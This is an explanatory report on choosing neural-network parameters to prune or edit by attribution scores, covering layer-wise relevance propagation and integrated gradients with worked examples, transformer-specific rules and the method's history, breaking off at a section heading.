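# Choosing important parameters in neural networks with layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients

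## What does it mean to choose parameters by an attribution score?

An attribution method divides a neural network's output, or a quantity computed from it, among the network's inputs, neurons or weights. Researchers mostly built such methods to explain single predictions, for instance by marking the pixels in a photograph that led to the label "corgi". The same calculation also gives every part inside the network a score. People now rank parts by these scores to decide which to delete, which to protect, and which to identify as responsible for a behaviour. This report focuses on two methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up how sensitive the output is at each point along a path from a neutral starting value to the actual value.

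Choosing parameters by an attribution score assumes that the network needs the high-scoring parameters and can do without the low-scoring ones. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) call this the "selector-faithfulness assumption" in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, where a selector is any scoring rule that ranks parameters to choose which ones to intervene on. They point out that the assumption can fail unnoticed, because a model pruned with a bad ranking may still reach its performance target after recovery training.

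### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each stage is a layer, the numbers that flow between stages are activations, and the numbers that training sets once and for all are parameters, nearly all of them weights. Most weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and returns

y = Wx + b

where W is a grid of weights and b a list of offsets called biases (many recent models have none). Each output number yᵢ is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with the weights from row i of the grid, plus bᵢ. Simple nonlinear functions stand between the linear layers; without them the whole chain would collapse into one linear layer.

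A gradient is the rate at which some quantity, usually the network's error, changes when one weight or activation changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all these rates in a single sweep from the output back to the input, and LRP and IG both reuse that sweep.

Language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which then travels through a stack of blocks. Each block adds something to the vector and passes it on, and the running total is called the residual stream. A block has two main parts:

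- **Attention** moves information between tokens. Its query, key and value projections are linear layers. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value flows across, and a fourth linear layer, the output projection, adds the result to the stream. Several attention heads do this side by side, each with its own slice of the projections.
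- **The MLP** (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. An up projection widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on it, and a down projection brings it back to size. Meta's Llama models also have a gate projection, which multiplies the widened vector element by element; the older OPT models lack it, as Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, explain.

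Normalisation layers rescale the vector before it enters each part. They hold very few parameters, and selectors usually leave them alone.

After the last block, a linear layer turns the stream into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. Another function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better.

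LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with seven linear layers each. Eswar and colleagues count 1,376,256 rows in these layers, or 43,008 per block. Two thirds of the rows belong to the gate and up projections.

### From a score to an intervention

The procedure is much the same for every attribution method. It starts with a target, the single number that the method divides up, which can be a logit, the loss, or a difference between logits. A difference is useful when the question is narrow. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the logit for "Mary" is high partly because any name would fit. Subtracting the logit for "John" cancels whatever favours both names, and what remains has more to do with working out who received the drink. For refusals, Eswar and colleagues use a similar margin between the logits of words that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and words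 that open a compliant answer ("Sure").

Next comes the calibration set, a sample of inputs on which to compute the scores. If Rₖ(x) is the score of part k on input x, its overall score is the average over the n inputs:

R̄ₖ = (1/n) · [Rₖ(x₁) + … + Rₖ(xₙ)]

One then sorts the parts by R̄ₖ, takes a chosen percentage from the top or bottom, and intervenes on them, most simply by setting them to zero.

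Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use this method in three ways. To prune a model, which means making it smaller, they score its weights on general text and delete the lowest-scoring ones. To locate a behaviour, they score the model's parts on examples of that behaviour and keep deleting the lowest-ranked parts for as long as performance on it stays above a threshold. The remaining parts are the "circuit". To edit out something unwanted, such as toxic replies, they score the parts once on general text and once on text that provokes those replies. They subtract the second set of scores from the first and delete the parts with the lowest results, which should be the ones that contribute to the toxic replies and little else. The same ranking can also pick out a few weights to fine-tune while the rest stay frozen, or a few to freeze while the rest are fine-tuned.

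### What can receive a score

The finest unit is the single weight. Pruning individual weights usually removes the largest share of a model for a given loss of quality, but it leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, which current chips handle poorly. Coarser units include attention heads and, in image networks, convolutional filters. A natural score for one of these units is the sum of its weights' scores.

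In between lies the neuron row: one row of a weight matrix, that is, all the weights that produce one output dimension of a layer. Zeroing row i and its bias gives

yᵢ = 0·x₁ + 0·x₂ + … + 0 = 0

for every possible input. Someone who left the weights alone and overwrote yᵢ with zero each time the network ran would get exactly the same behaviour. The difference is practical: the edit to the weights is permanent and leaves an ordinary model file that needs no extra code to run. Eswar and colleagues chose the intervention partly for that reason. They exclude the embedding and the final layer, where each row belongs to one vocabulary entry and zeroing it would wipe out a token.

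The effect of zeroing an output dimension depends on which matrix it belongs to. In a down projection, it removes the layer's contribution to one coordinate of the residual stream but leaves what earlier layers added there. In a Llama MLP, gate output i is passed through a nonlinear function that maps zero to zero, then multiplied by up output i. Zeroing gate row i therefore has the same effect as zeroing up row i, and a ranking that puts one near the top and the other near the bottom must be wrong about at least one of them.

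Activations can also receive scores. An activation has a separate value at each token of each text, but the model uses the same row of weights at every token, so deleting a row removes it everywhere.

### Decisions that come before the method

Two people can use the same attribution method on the same model and end up with different rankings, because several choices come first.

One choice is how to treat the sign of the relevance. In an image classifier, parts that respond to corgi features get positive relevance for "corgi", while parts that respond to cat features may get negative relevance because they lower the corgi score. Parts with relevance near zero have little effect. Pruning could therefore start with either the most negative parts or those nearest zero. *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a setting to tune, with the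 option of replacing each part's average relevance by its absolute value. But if a part scores +2 on half the texts and −2 on the other half, its average is zero, and taking the absolute value afterwards still ranks it with the parts that do almost nothing. Taking absolute values before averaging would rank it near the top.

A weight's score on a text is the sum of its contributions at every token, and these can cancel too. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) avoids this sum. It scores the internal features of a substitute model that imitates the original, with a separate score for each feature at each token, and keeps the largest in absolute value for each prompt. It can do this because it scores activations rather than weights.

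The selection also depends on which parts are ranked against each other. A global ranking compares every part with every other, so it can remove nearly all of one layer and none of another. A local ranking removes the same share from each layer, or even from each row. Neither is always better. For compression, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues rank weights within each row, because earlier work had found that wider comparisons gave worse results. When they looked for circuits in a small OPT model, Wanda (a selector that takes little compute, defined below) did best with ranking within rows, whereas LRP and plain gradients did best with global ranking. Comparing selectors under a single ranking scheme can therefore favour one of them.

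The choice of calibration text probably matters most. General text usually means Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) or crawled web pages (C4). Task-specific text can be very narrow, such as the toxic set of 93 prompts used by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues. Scores measure importance only for the text used, so a row that only helps with French will look useless on English Wikipedia. The amount of text also varies. Both language-model papers use 128 general samples, but Eswar and colleagues cap each sample at 128 tokens, while Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use 2,048 tokens per sample, sixteen times as much text.

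### Cheap selectors for comparison

LRP needs at least one backward sweep per input and IG needs many, so they have to outperform rules that need almost no computation. Four such rules recur in the literature, and this section gives them in the form that Eswar and colleagues use for rows.

**Random** gives each row a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It shows how much damage comes from deleting anything at all.

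**Magnitude** is the average absolute weight in the row, and it needs no data. The idea is plausible but has drawn objections for decades. In *Skeletonization*, a 1988 paper on trimming networks, Mozer and Smolensky listed ways in which a unit with large outgoing weights can still be unimportant: the effects may cancel, the next units may already be saturated, or the next units' own outgoing weights may be small. They also trained a tiny network on a task where one of four inputs determined the answer and two others only correlated with it. The learned weights followed the correlations (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01), but removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other hardly changed it.

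**Mean activation** is the average absolute value of the row's output over the calibration set. It gives a high score to a unit whose output is large but nearly constant, even though such a unit carries no information and a bias could replace it. Mozer and Smolensky also described this problem.

**Wanda**, a pruning rule from 2023, multiplies the absolute size of a weight by the size of the input it acts on:

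score of Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the calibration tokens. Suppose a weight of 0.1 acts on an input of size 50, and a weight of 2 on an input of size 0.5. Wanda scores them 5 and 1, while magnitude ranks them the other way round. To score a whole row, Eswar and colleagues add up the products along it, with the root mean square of each input in place of the norm (a change of constant factor only). The summing is a bigger change than it looks. In LLaMA-3.1-8B a down-projection row has 14,336 inputs and every other row has 4,096, so down-projection rows enter a global ranking with a head start. A poor result for this row version says little about Wanda in its original role, comparing single weights.

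None of these four formulas contains a target. Magnitude doesn't depend on the data. Wanda and mean activation change with the calibration text, but neither can measure importance for a particular logit.

### Where the idea came from

Relevance-based pruning began as an attempt to improve on pruning by magnitude. Mozer and Smolensky (1988) defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for each unit, so they estimated it. They treated each unit's output as multiplied by a coefficient, 1 in normal use and 0 for removal, and estimated the effect of removal from the slope of the error at 1. By the chain rule, that slope is the unit's activation times its gradient, a product that also appears in LRP and IG. They removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated. Le Cun, Denker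 and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used curvature instead, because the error of a fully trained network is at a minimum, where first derivatives vanish. They scored a weight u as hu²/2, where h is the second derivative of the error with respect to u. On a digit-reading network with 2,578 free parameters, deletion by this score raised the error far less than deletion by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the graph. Their score treats the weights as if they did not interact. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), dropped this simplification, kept all the second derivatives, and reported that both magnitude and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. LRP was introduced in 2015 to produce heatmaps over pixels, but it also computes a relevance for every hidden neuron, and by 2021 researchers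 were using those scores to prune image classifiers. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues extended the approach to vision transformers in 2024 and to language models a year later. Chen and colleagues trace a parallel line from the 1988 paper to attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input.

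## How does LRP score a neuron or a weight?

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for image classifiers in 2015. Its core rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. Most later work on LRP adapts that rule to types of layers that image classifiers did not have at the time.

### The basic rule

Take a neuron j. Before its nonlinear function acts, it holds a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below:

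zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ  and  zⱼ = z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + …

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. (The LRP literature writes the input first, so wᵢⱼ sits in row j of the weight matrix.) If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, then neuron i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In words, an input that supplied 40% of the sum gets 40% of the relevance. A neuron usually feeds many neurons above it, and its own relevance is the total that comes back from all of them:

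Rᵢ = Rᵢ←₁ + Rᵢ←₂ + …

LRP starts at the output, where the relevance equals the target, and can stop before reaching the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads and stopped at the layer that contained them.

Conservation follows directly. The fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ for any neuron j add up to 1, because zⱼ is the sum of the zᵢⱼ. Each neuron therefore passes down exactly what it received:

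Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ

LRP scores keep the scale of the output however deep the network is. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts this with gradients, which can shrink or explode as they are propagated back through the layers. A stable scale helps with global rankings, which compare neurons or weights across early and late layers.

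A bias bⱼ is part of the sum zⱼ but comes from no input, so a fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance goes to the bias and stops there. Bach and colleagues treated the bias as one more neuron, with activation 1 and weight bⱼ, so the total relevance is conserved when the bias's share is counted. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) mentions two alternatives: spreading the bias's share equally over the inputs, or leaving the bias out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking LRP code by setting every bias to zero and seeing whether the input scores add up to the logit.

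### From neurons to weights

The relevance Rᵢ←ⱼ passes along a single connection, so it can serve as the score of the weight wᵢⱼ. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use this score, which they took from earlier work on network compression, to prune individual weights of language models.

The weights into neuron j make up neuron row j. The row's score is the sum of their scores, which equals Rⱼ, the relevance of the row's output, minus any share that went to a bias.

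A network small enough to do by hand shows how this works. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = 2h₁ + h₂

ReLU is the nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the hidden neurons are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, and the output is 5.

The output's relevance is 5. Of that sum, h₁ supplied 2 · 1 = 2 and h₂ supplied 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance among its incoming weights:

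| Weight | Contribution zᵢⱼ | Fraction of zⱼ | Relevance to divide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ (3) | 3 | 3/1 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ to h₁ (−1) | −2 | −2/1 | 2 | −4 |
| x₁ to h₂ (1) | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ to h₂ (1) | 2 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 |

The inputs collect 6 + 1 = 7 and −4 + 2 = −2, which again makes 5.

The scores 6 and −4 are large relative to the output of 5 because h₁ is the small remainder of two larger contributions that nearly cancel. Deleting the weight that scores 6 would lower the output by 2, not 6, because h₁ can't fall below zero.

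The ranking also depends on whether single weights or whole rows are pruned. Pruning single weights by absolute score first removes the two weights into h₂, which score 1 and 2. Pruning whole rows first removes the row of h₁, which scores 2, while the row of h₂ scores 3. Both rankings come from the same backward pass on the same input.

### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, which can be zero or close to it. Suppose x₂ were 2.99, so that z₁ = 0.01, and h₁ still had a relevance of 2. Its weights would get scores of 600 and −598. This can't happen in the example network, because the relevance of h₁ shrinks along with h₁, but it can happen in a deep network if some other rule assigns relevance to a neuron whose value is near zero.

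The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator and pushes it away from zero:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

with sign(0) counted as 1. To see the effect, return to x₂ = 2 and rerun the h₁ step with ε = 1. The denominator rises from 1 to 2, and the weights get 3/2 · 2 = 3 and −2/2 · 2 = −2. Those add up to 1, so ε has absorbed half of the relevance. Without a bias, the absorbed fraction is ε/(|zⱼ| + ε), which means that the rule mostly mutes neurons with small sums. At zⱼ = 100 the loss would be only 1%. In practice ε is tiny (Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues give 10⁻⁶ as typical) and absorbs next to nothing.

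The γ-rule, which Montavon and colleagues described in 2019, gives extra weight to positive contributions. For layers whose inputs are never negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU, it reads

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where w⁺ is w if w is positive and zero otherwise. With γ = 1, the positive contribution to h₁ doubles from 3 to 6 while the negative one stays at −2. They add up to 4, so the weights get 6/4 · 2 = 3 and −2/4 · 2 = −1. The total is still 2, and the two scores no longer dwarf it.

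As γ grows without limit, the scores approach 2 and 0, and negative contributions drop out. This limit is called the z⁺-rule, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that it is the same rule as a method called Excitation Backprop. The 2021 work that pruned image classifiers by LRP used the z⁺-rule. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues observe in their 2024 paper that with only positive scores, there is no need to choose whether to delete the negative parts or the near-zero parts first.

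One network can use different rules for different layers. In that same paper they split each image classifier into four groups of layers (the first quarter of the hidden layers, the middle half, the last quarter, and the final classification layers) and searched for the combination of rules that worked best for pruning. Language models have needed less tuning. Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in the relevance maps of vision transformers but not in those of large language models, so they use the γ-rule for the linear layers of vision transformers and the ε-rule for linear layers elsewhere.

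### LRP as an altered gradient

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives every neuron a score equal to its activation times its gradient. The proof works down from the output. There, the relevance is the output value itself, and the gradient of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for every neuron j in some layer:

Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ. If neuron j is active, ReLU leaves its sum unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ and Rⱼ/zⱼ = gⱼ. The basic rule then gives neuron i in the layer below

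Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ · (Rⱼ/zⱼ) = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ

and by the chain rule the last sum is the gradient for neuron i. An inactive neuron has zero activation and passes no gradient, so it adds nothing on either side, provided one counts 0/0 as 0.

In the example, the output rises at a rate of 2 · 3 + 1 · 1 = 7 as x₁ increases, and multiplying this rate by x₁ = 1 gives the relevance 7. For x₂, the rate is 2 · (−1) + 1 = −1, and multiplying it by x₂ = 2 gives −2. If the network has no biases, these products add up to the output. Biases make the sum differ from the output by their share, but the products still match the basic rule.

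The weights obey the same identity. The score can be factored in two ways:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ · (wᵢⱼRⱼ/zⱼ) = wᵢⱼ · (aᵢRⱼ/zⱼ)

The right-hand side is the weight times its gradient. The weight of 3 into h₁ has gradient 2 · 1 = 2, so the product is 3 · 2 = 6. For ReLU networks, basic LRP gives the same score as the activation-times-gradient product that Mozer and Smolensky used in 1988. The scores differ only when another rule replaces the basic one.

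In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) used this equivalence to find the parts of a transformer where gradient times value, their default LRP rule, breaks conservation. They corrected the rule only in those parts.

The equivalence also makes LRP easy to program. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) writes every relevance as aᵢρᵢ, where the "propagation coefficient" ρᵢ replaces the gradient, and uses ρᵢ to improve attribution patching. Ordinary backpropagation computes ρᵢ if one changes the backward pass of a few layers. Toolboxes such as Zennit and LXT do this by overwriting the layers' backward functions. A lighter method is to "detach" certain numbers, which is a standard feature of deep-learning software. A detached number keeps its value in the forward pass, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. This changes the gradients without changing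 the network's output.

Arras and colleagues proved that detaching the right numbers reproduces the explicit LRP rules, including those of AttnLRP (described in the attention section below). Their version of AttnLRP ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same shortcut to forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance over many samples. Both approaches require someone to choose which layers to alter. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to remove that step by running LRP on the graph of elementary operations that the software already records. It processes each operation only after all the relevance from above has reached it.

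### Rules for the parts of a transformer

Several steps in a transformer are not weighted sums, so LRP replaces each of them with a linear function in the backward pass. This function can pass through the origin and the actual output, which preserves the total relevance. It can also be the tangent at the actual point, but a tangent usually misses the origin, and its constant term then absorbs relevance as a bias does.

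**Residual additions** need no new rule because addition is linear. If a coordinate of the residual stream holds 4, a block adds 1, and the result has relevance 10, then 8 goes to the old content and 2 to the block. Only the relevance that enters a block reaches its weights, so the total that stays constant from layer to layer also includes the relevance that bypasses the block through the stream.

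**Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its own size. Doubling the input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient in the direction of the input is close to zero, and gradient times value sums to nearly nothing. For LayerNorm, the common version that also subtracts the mean, Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of relevance that gets through is

1 − Var(x) / (c + Var(x))

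where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and c = 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives. Their remedy is to detach the divisor. What remains is subtraction of the mean and multiplication by a fixed number, both linear, so the linear rule applies and conserves the total. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. With its divisor detached, each output coordinate depends on one input coordinate, and relevance passes straight through.

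**Activation functions** take one number and return one number, so the identity rule passes all the relevance to the single input. This matches gradient times value for ReLU, but not for the smooth functions in recent models. SiLU, the function in Llama's gates, multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, near x = −1.28, where its slope is zero. Gradient times value would give a neuron at that point no relevance, although its output is not zero. Detaching the factor (treating it as a constant when computing the gradient) makes the slope equal to output divided by input, which yields the identity rule.

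The Llama MLP contains **gated products**, and gradient times value counts the relevance of a product twice. If 3 · 4 = 12 has relevance 12, the 3 gets 3 · 4 = 12 and the 4 gets 4 · 3 = 12, for a total of 24 instead of 12. The half rule fixes this by giving 6 to each factor. In code, one detaches half of the product, which halves the gradient.

An equal split suits the ranking of neuron rows because zeroing gate row i has the same effect on a Llama model as zeroing up row i. Under the half rule with a negligible ε, the two rows receive the same relevance at every token and therefore the same average score. An older rule for products also conserves relevance, but it assigns all of it to the signal and none to the gate, so it would rank the two rows far apart.

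### Two ways through attention

In an attention head, the output for a token is a weighted sum of value vectors:

o = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The match scores sᵢ are scaled products of a query with keys. A function called softmax turns them into the attention weights pᵢ, which are positive and add up to 1. The input therefore affects the output through both the values and the attention weights. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times value fails to conserve relevance here whenever the match scores are correlated with the tokens' content, as they nearly always are. Some heads then get too much relevance and others too little, which is a serious fault in a method for ranking heads.

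Their solution, which later authors call CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), is to detach the attention weights, which takes one line of code per head. The head then becomes a linear layer with weights pᵢ, and all the relevance goes to the values. This conserves the total relevance, and they cite earlier success with the same approach in LSTMs, an older type of language model.

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP stops the relevance at the softmax and so leaves part of the head unexplained. Their method, AttnLRP, also follows the attention weights. As You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set it out, there are three steps:

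1. Each product pᵢvᵢ gives half its relevance to the attention weight and half to the value.
2. The relevance of the attention weights passes through the softmax to the match scores by the rule R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σₖ R(pₖ)).
3. Each match score gives half its relevance to the query and half to the key, in proportion to the products of their coordinates.

The softmax step uses the tangent and does not conserve relevance. For example, suppose a token attends to two others with match scores 1.1 and 0, so that the attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are the single numbers 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5, and suppose its relevance is also 5. CP-LRP assigns relevance 3 and 2 to the values. AttnLRP assigns them 1.5 and 1, and assigns the same amounts to the attention weights. The first match score then gets 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second gets 0.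 The first score's relevance is negative because the first value is lower than the output, so attending to it more would lower the output. The softmax step received 2.5 units of relevance and passed on −0.41, and the constant term of the tangent absorbed the difference.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. Softmax returns 1/N for each of N inputs even if every input is zero, so part of its output does not depend on the inputs, and they argue that a rule should treat that part as a bias. Earlier methods tried to preserve the total. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), for example, also expanded the softmax around a point, but divided the constant term equally among the inputs. If one of those inputs is close to zero, the ratio in the basic rule becomes extremely large. Achtibat and colleagues report that most variants of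 this kind can become numerically unstable. CP-LRP avoids the instability by not propagating relevance through the softmax.

CP-LRP and AttnLRP differ more when used to choose parameters than when used to explain a prediction. Under CP-LRP, queries and keys receive no relevance, so every weight in the query and key projections scores zero on every text. Pruning the weights with the lowest absolute scores across the whole model would therefore remove both projections in every block first, and ranking the weights within those matrices would be impossible because their scores are all equal. Anyone who uses CP-LRP has to leave these weights out or score them another way. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use AttnLRP for their language models.

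Neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP is consistently better at identifying which input tokens matter. Arras and colleagues tested how well each one picks out the subject that determines a verb's form. AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 models, CP-LRP did better on GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Both approaches are still used. *Playing the network backward* lists a 2026 method, DAVE, that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* takes its rules from AttnLRP.

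### What it costs

CP-LRP and AttnLRP both score every neuron and every weight with one forward pass and one backward pass per input. CP-LRP can run slightly faster than a plain gradient, since detaching removes work from the backward pass. AttnLRP adds some elementwise multiplications and divisions. Scoring the neuron rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B by deleting them one at a time would take well over a million forward passes on a single text.

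Wanda takes even less compute because it needs only the forward pass, and it also needs less data. In tests on TinyLlama, a small Llama-style model, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues found that the distribution of Wanda's scores barely changed when they computed it from one sample instead of 128. LRP's scores varied much more. Pruning by LRP's rankings gave erratic results with small calibration sets, but the results kept improving as the sets grew. The compute needed for a usable LRP ranking therefore depends largely on how many texts it takes for the average scores to stabilize.

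## How do integrated gradients score a neuron or a weight?

In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule multiplies each activation by its gradient at the actual input. Integrated gradients (IG) replaces that gradient with its average along a path that ends at the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to score a network's inputs, and later researchers extended it to neurons and weights.

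### The formula

IG needs a baseline x′, the point where the path starts. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture for image networks and all-zero token vectors for text. The path is the straight line from x′ to the actual input x, and a number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on it. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the target. In words, the score is the distance that input i travels, times the average slope of F with respect to that input along the way.

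The average matters when the output has levelled off. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. This flattening is called saturation. On the path from the baseline 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and IG gives x a score of 2 · 1/2 = 1. The basic LRP rule has the same trouble as the gradient here. The ReLU is inactive at x = 2, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1, which is a bias.

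### Completeness and the other axioms

The scores in the example add up to the change in output, and this holds in general:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

To prove this property, completeness, write G(α) for the output at position α on the path. By the chain rule,

G′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives G(1) − G(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. This still holds with ReLU's kinks because the output is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. If the output at the baseline is zero, the scores add up to F(x), as they do under LRP's conservation.

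Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify IG because they found that experiments could not distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the network. The sensitivity axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Completeness guarantees this, since that feature must account for the whole difference in output. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any variable that the function does not depend on. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their scores.

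Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients satisfy this axiom, so IG does too, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can violate it. The axiom is less useful for choosing parameters than for explaining predictions, because two networks with the same outputs can have different numbers of neurons, and then their weights can't be matched one to one and given equal scores. For a hidden layer, the axiom only guarantees that scores stay the same when the rest of the network is rewritten without changing what it computes.

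Paths other than the straight line also satisfy these axioms. Any path from the baseline to the input yields a complete set of scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman to show that only such path methods combine completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and a zero score for irrelevant variables. They then add a symmetry axiom, which requires two inputs to get the same score if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have the same value and the same baseline. The straight line is the only single path that always satisfies this axiom.

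Friedman's theorem comes from the economics of cost sharing, where the problem is to divide the cost of a shared project that depends on every participant's demand. Under the Aumann-Shapley method of 1974, all demands grow from zero in fixed proportion, and each participant pays the average marginal cost of their own demand along the way. IG uses the same formula, with the network's output as the cost. The alternative Shapley-Shubik method raises the demands one at a time and averages over every possible order. The two methods disagree on min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. IG assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line, while Shapley-Shubik assigns 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Later work has added more sets of axioms that lead to IG, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution*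 (2026) points out that each of these results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Three ways to score the inside of a network

**A path over the inputs.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, keep the original path and measure how much of the attribution flows through a hidden neuron h. They call the result conductance:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

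Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to remove the sum over inputs:

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

A neuron's conductance is the sum, over the steps along the path, of its gradient times the change in its activation since the previous step. A neuron whose activation never changes scores zero, however large that activation is. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′) if no connection bypasses the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the MLP's neurons, so their conductances account for only part of the total.

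**A path over the activations.** Here one takes the layer's actual activations h, chooses a baseline h′ for them, and moves along the straight line between the two while the rest of the network runs as usual:

IG(hⱼ) = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hⱼ dα

When IG follows a path between inputs, the activations usually trace a curve, and every point on it comes from some input. Points on a straight line between activations may not correspond to any input, but the baseline can be exactly zero. This suits the scoring of neuron rows, since zeroing a row sets its output to zero. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applies IG separately to the attention and MLP parts of each BERT layer and multiplies the results to trace how tokens influence one another within the layer. Completeness at each boundary plays the role of LRP's conservation. The target is the distance a token's output vector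 moves from its baseline value, not a logit, so the scores describe the flow inside a layer rather than its effect on the prediction.

**A path over the weights.** The input stays fixed, and the weights grow from zero to their trained values:

IG(wᵢⱼ) = wᵢⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αW)/∂wᵢⱼ dα

*IGU-LoRA*, by Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a variant of this formula to score the weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model.

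| What moves | What the scores add up to | Gradient passes for m steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Change in output from the baseline input, for each full layer | m for all layers together |
| Activations of one layer | Change in output from that layer's baseline | m for each layer |
| All weights | Change in output from the network with zero weights | m for all weights together |

### Moving one unit or all of them

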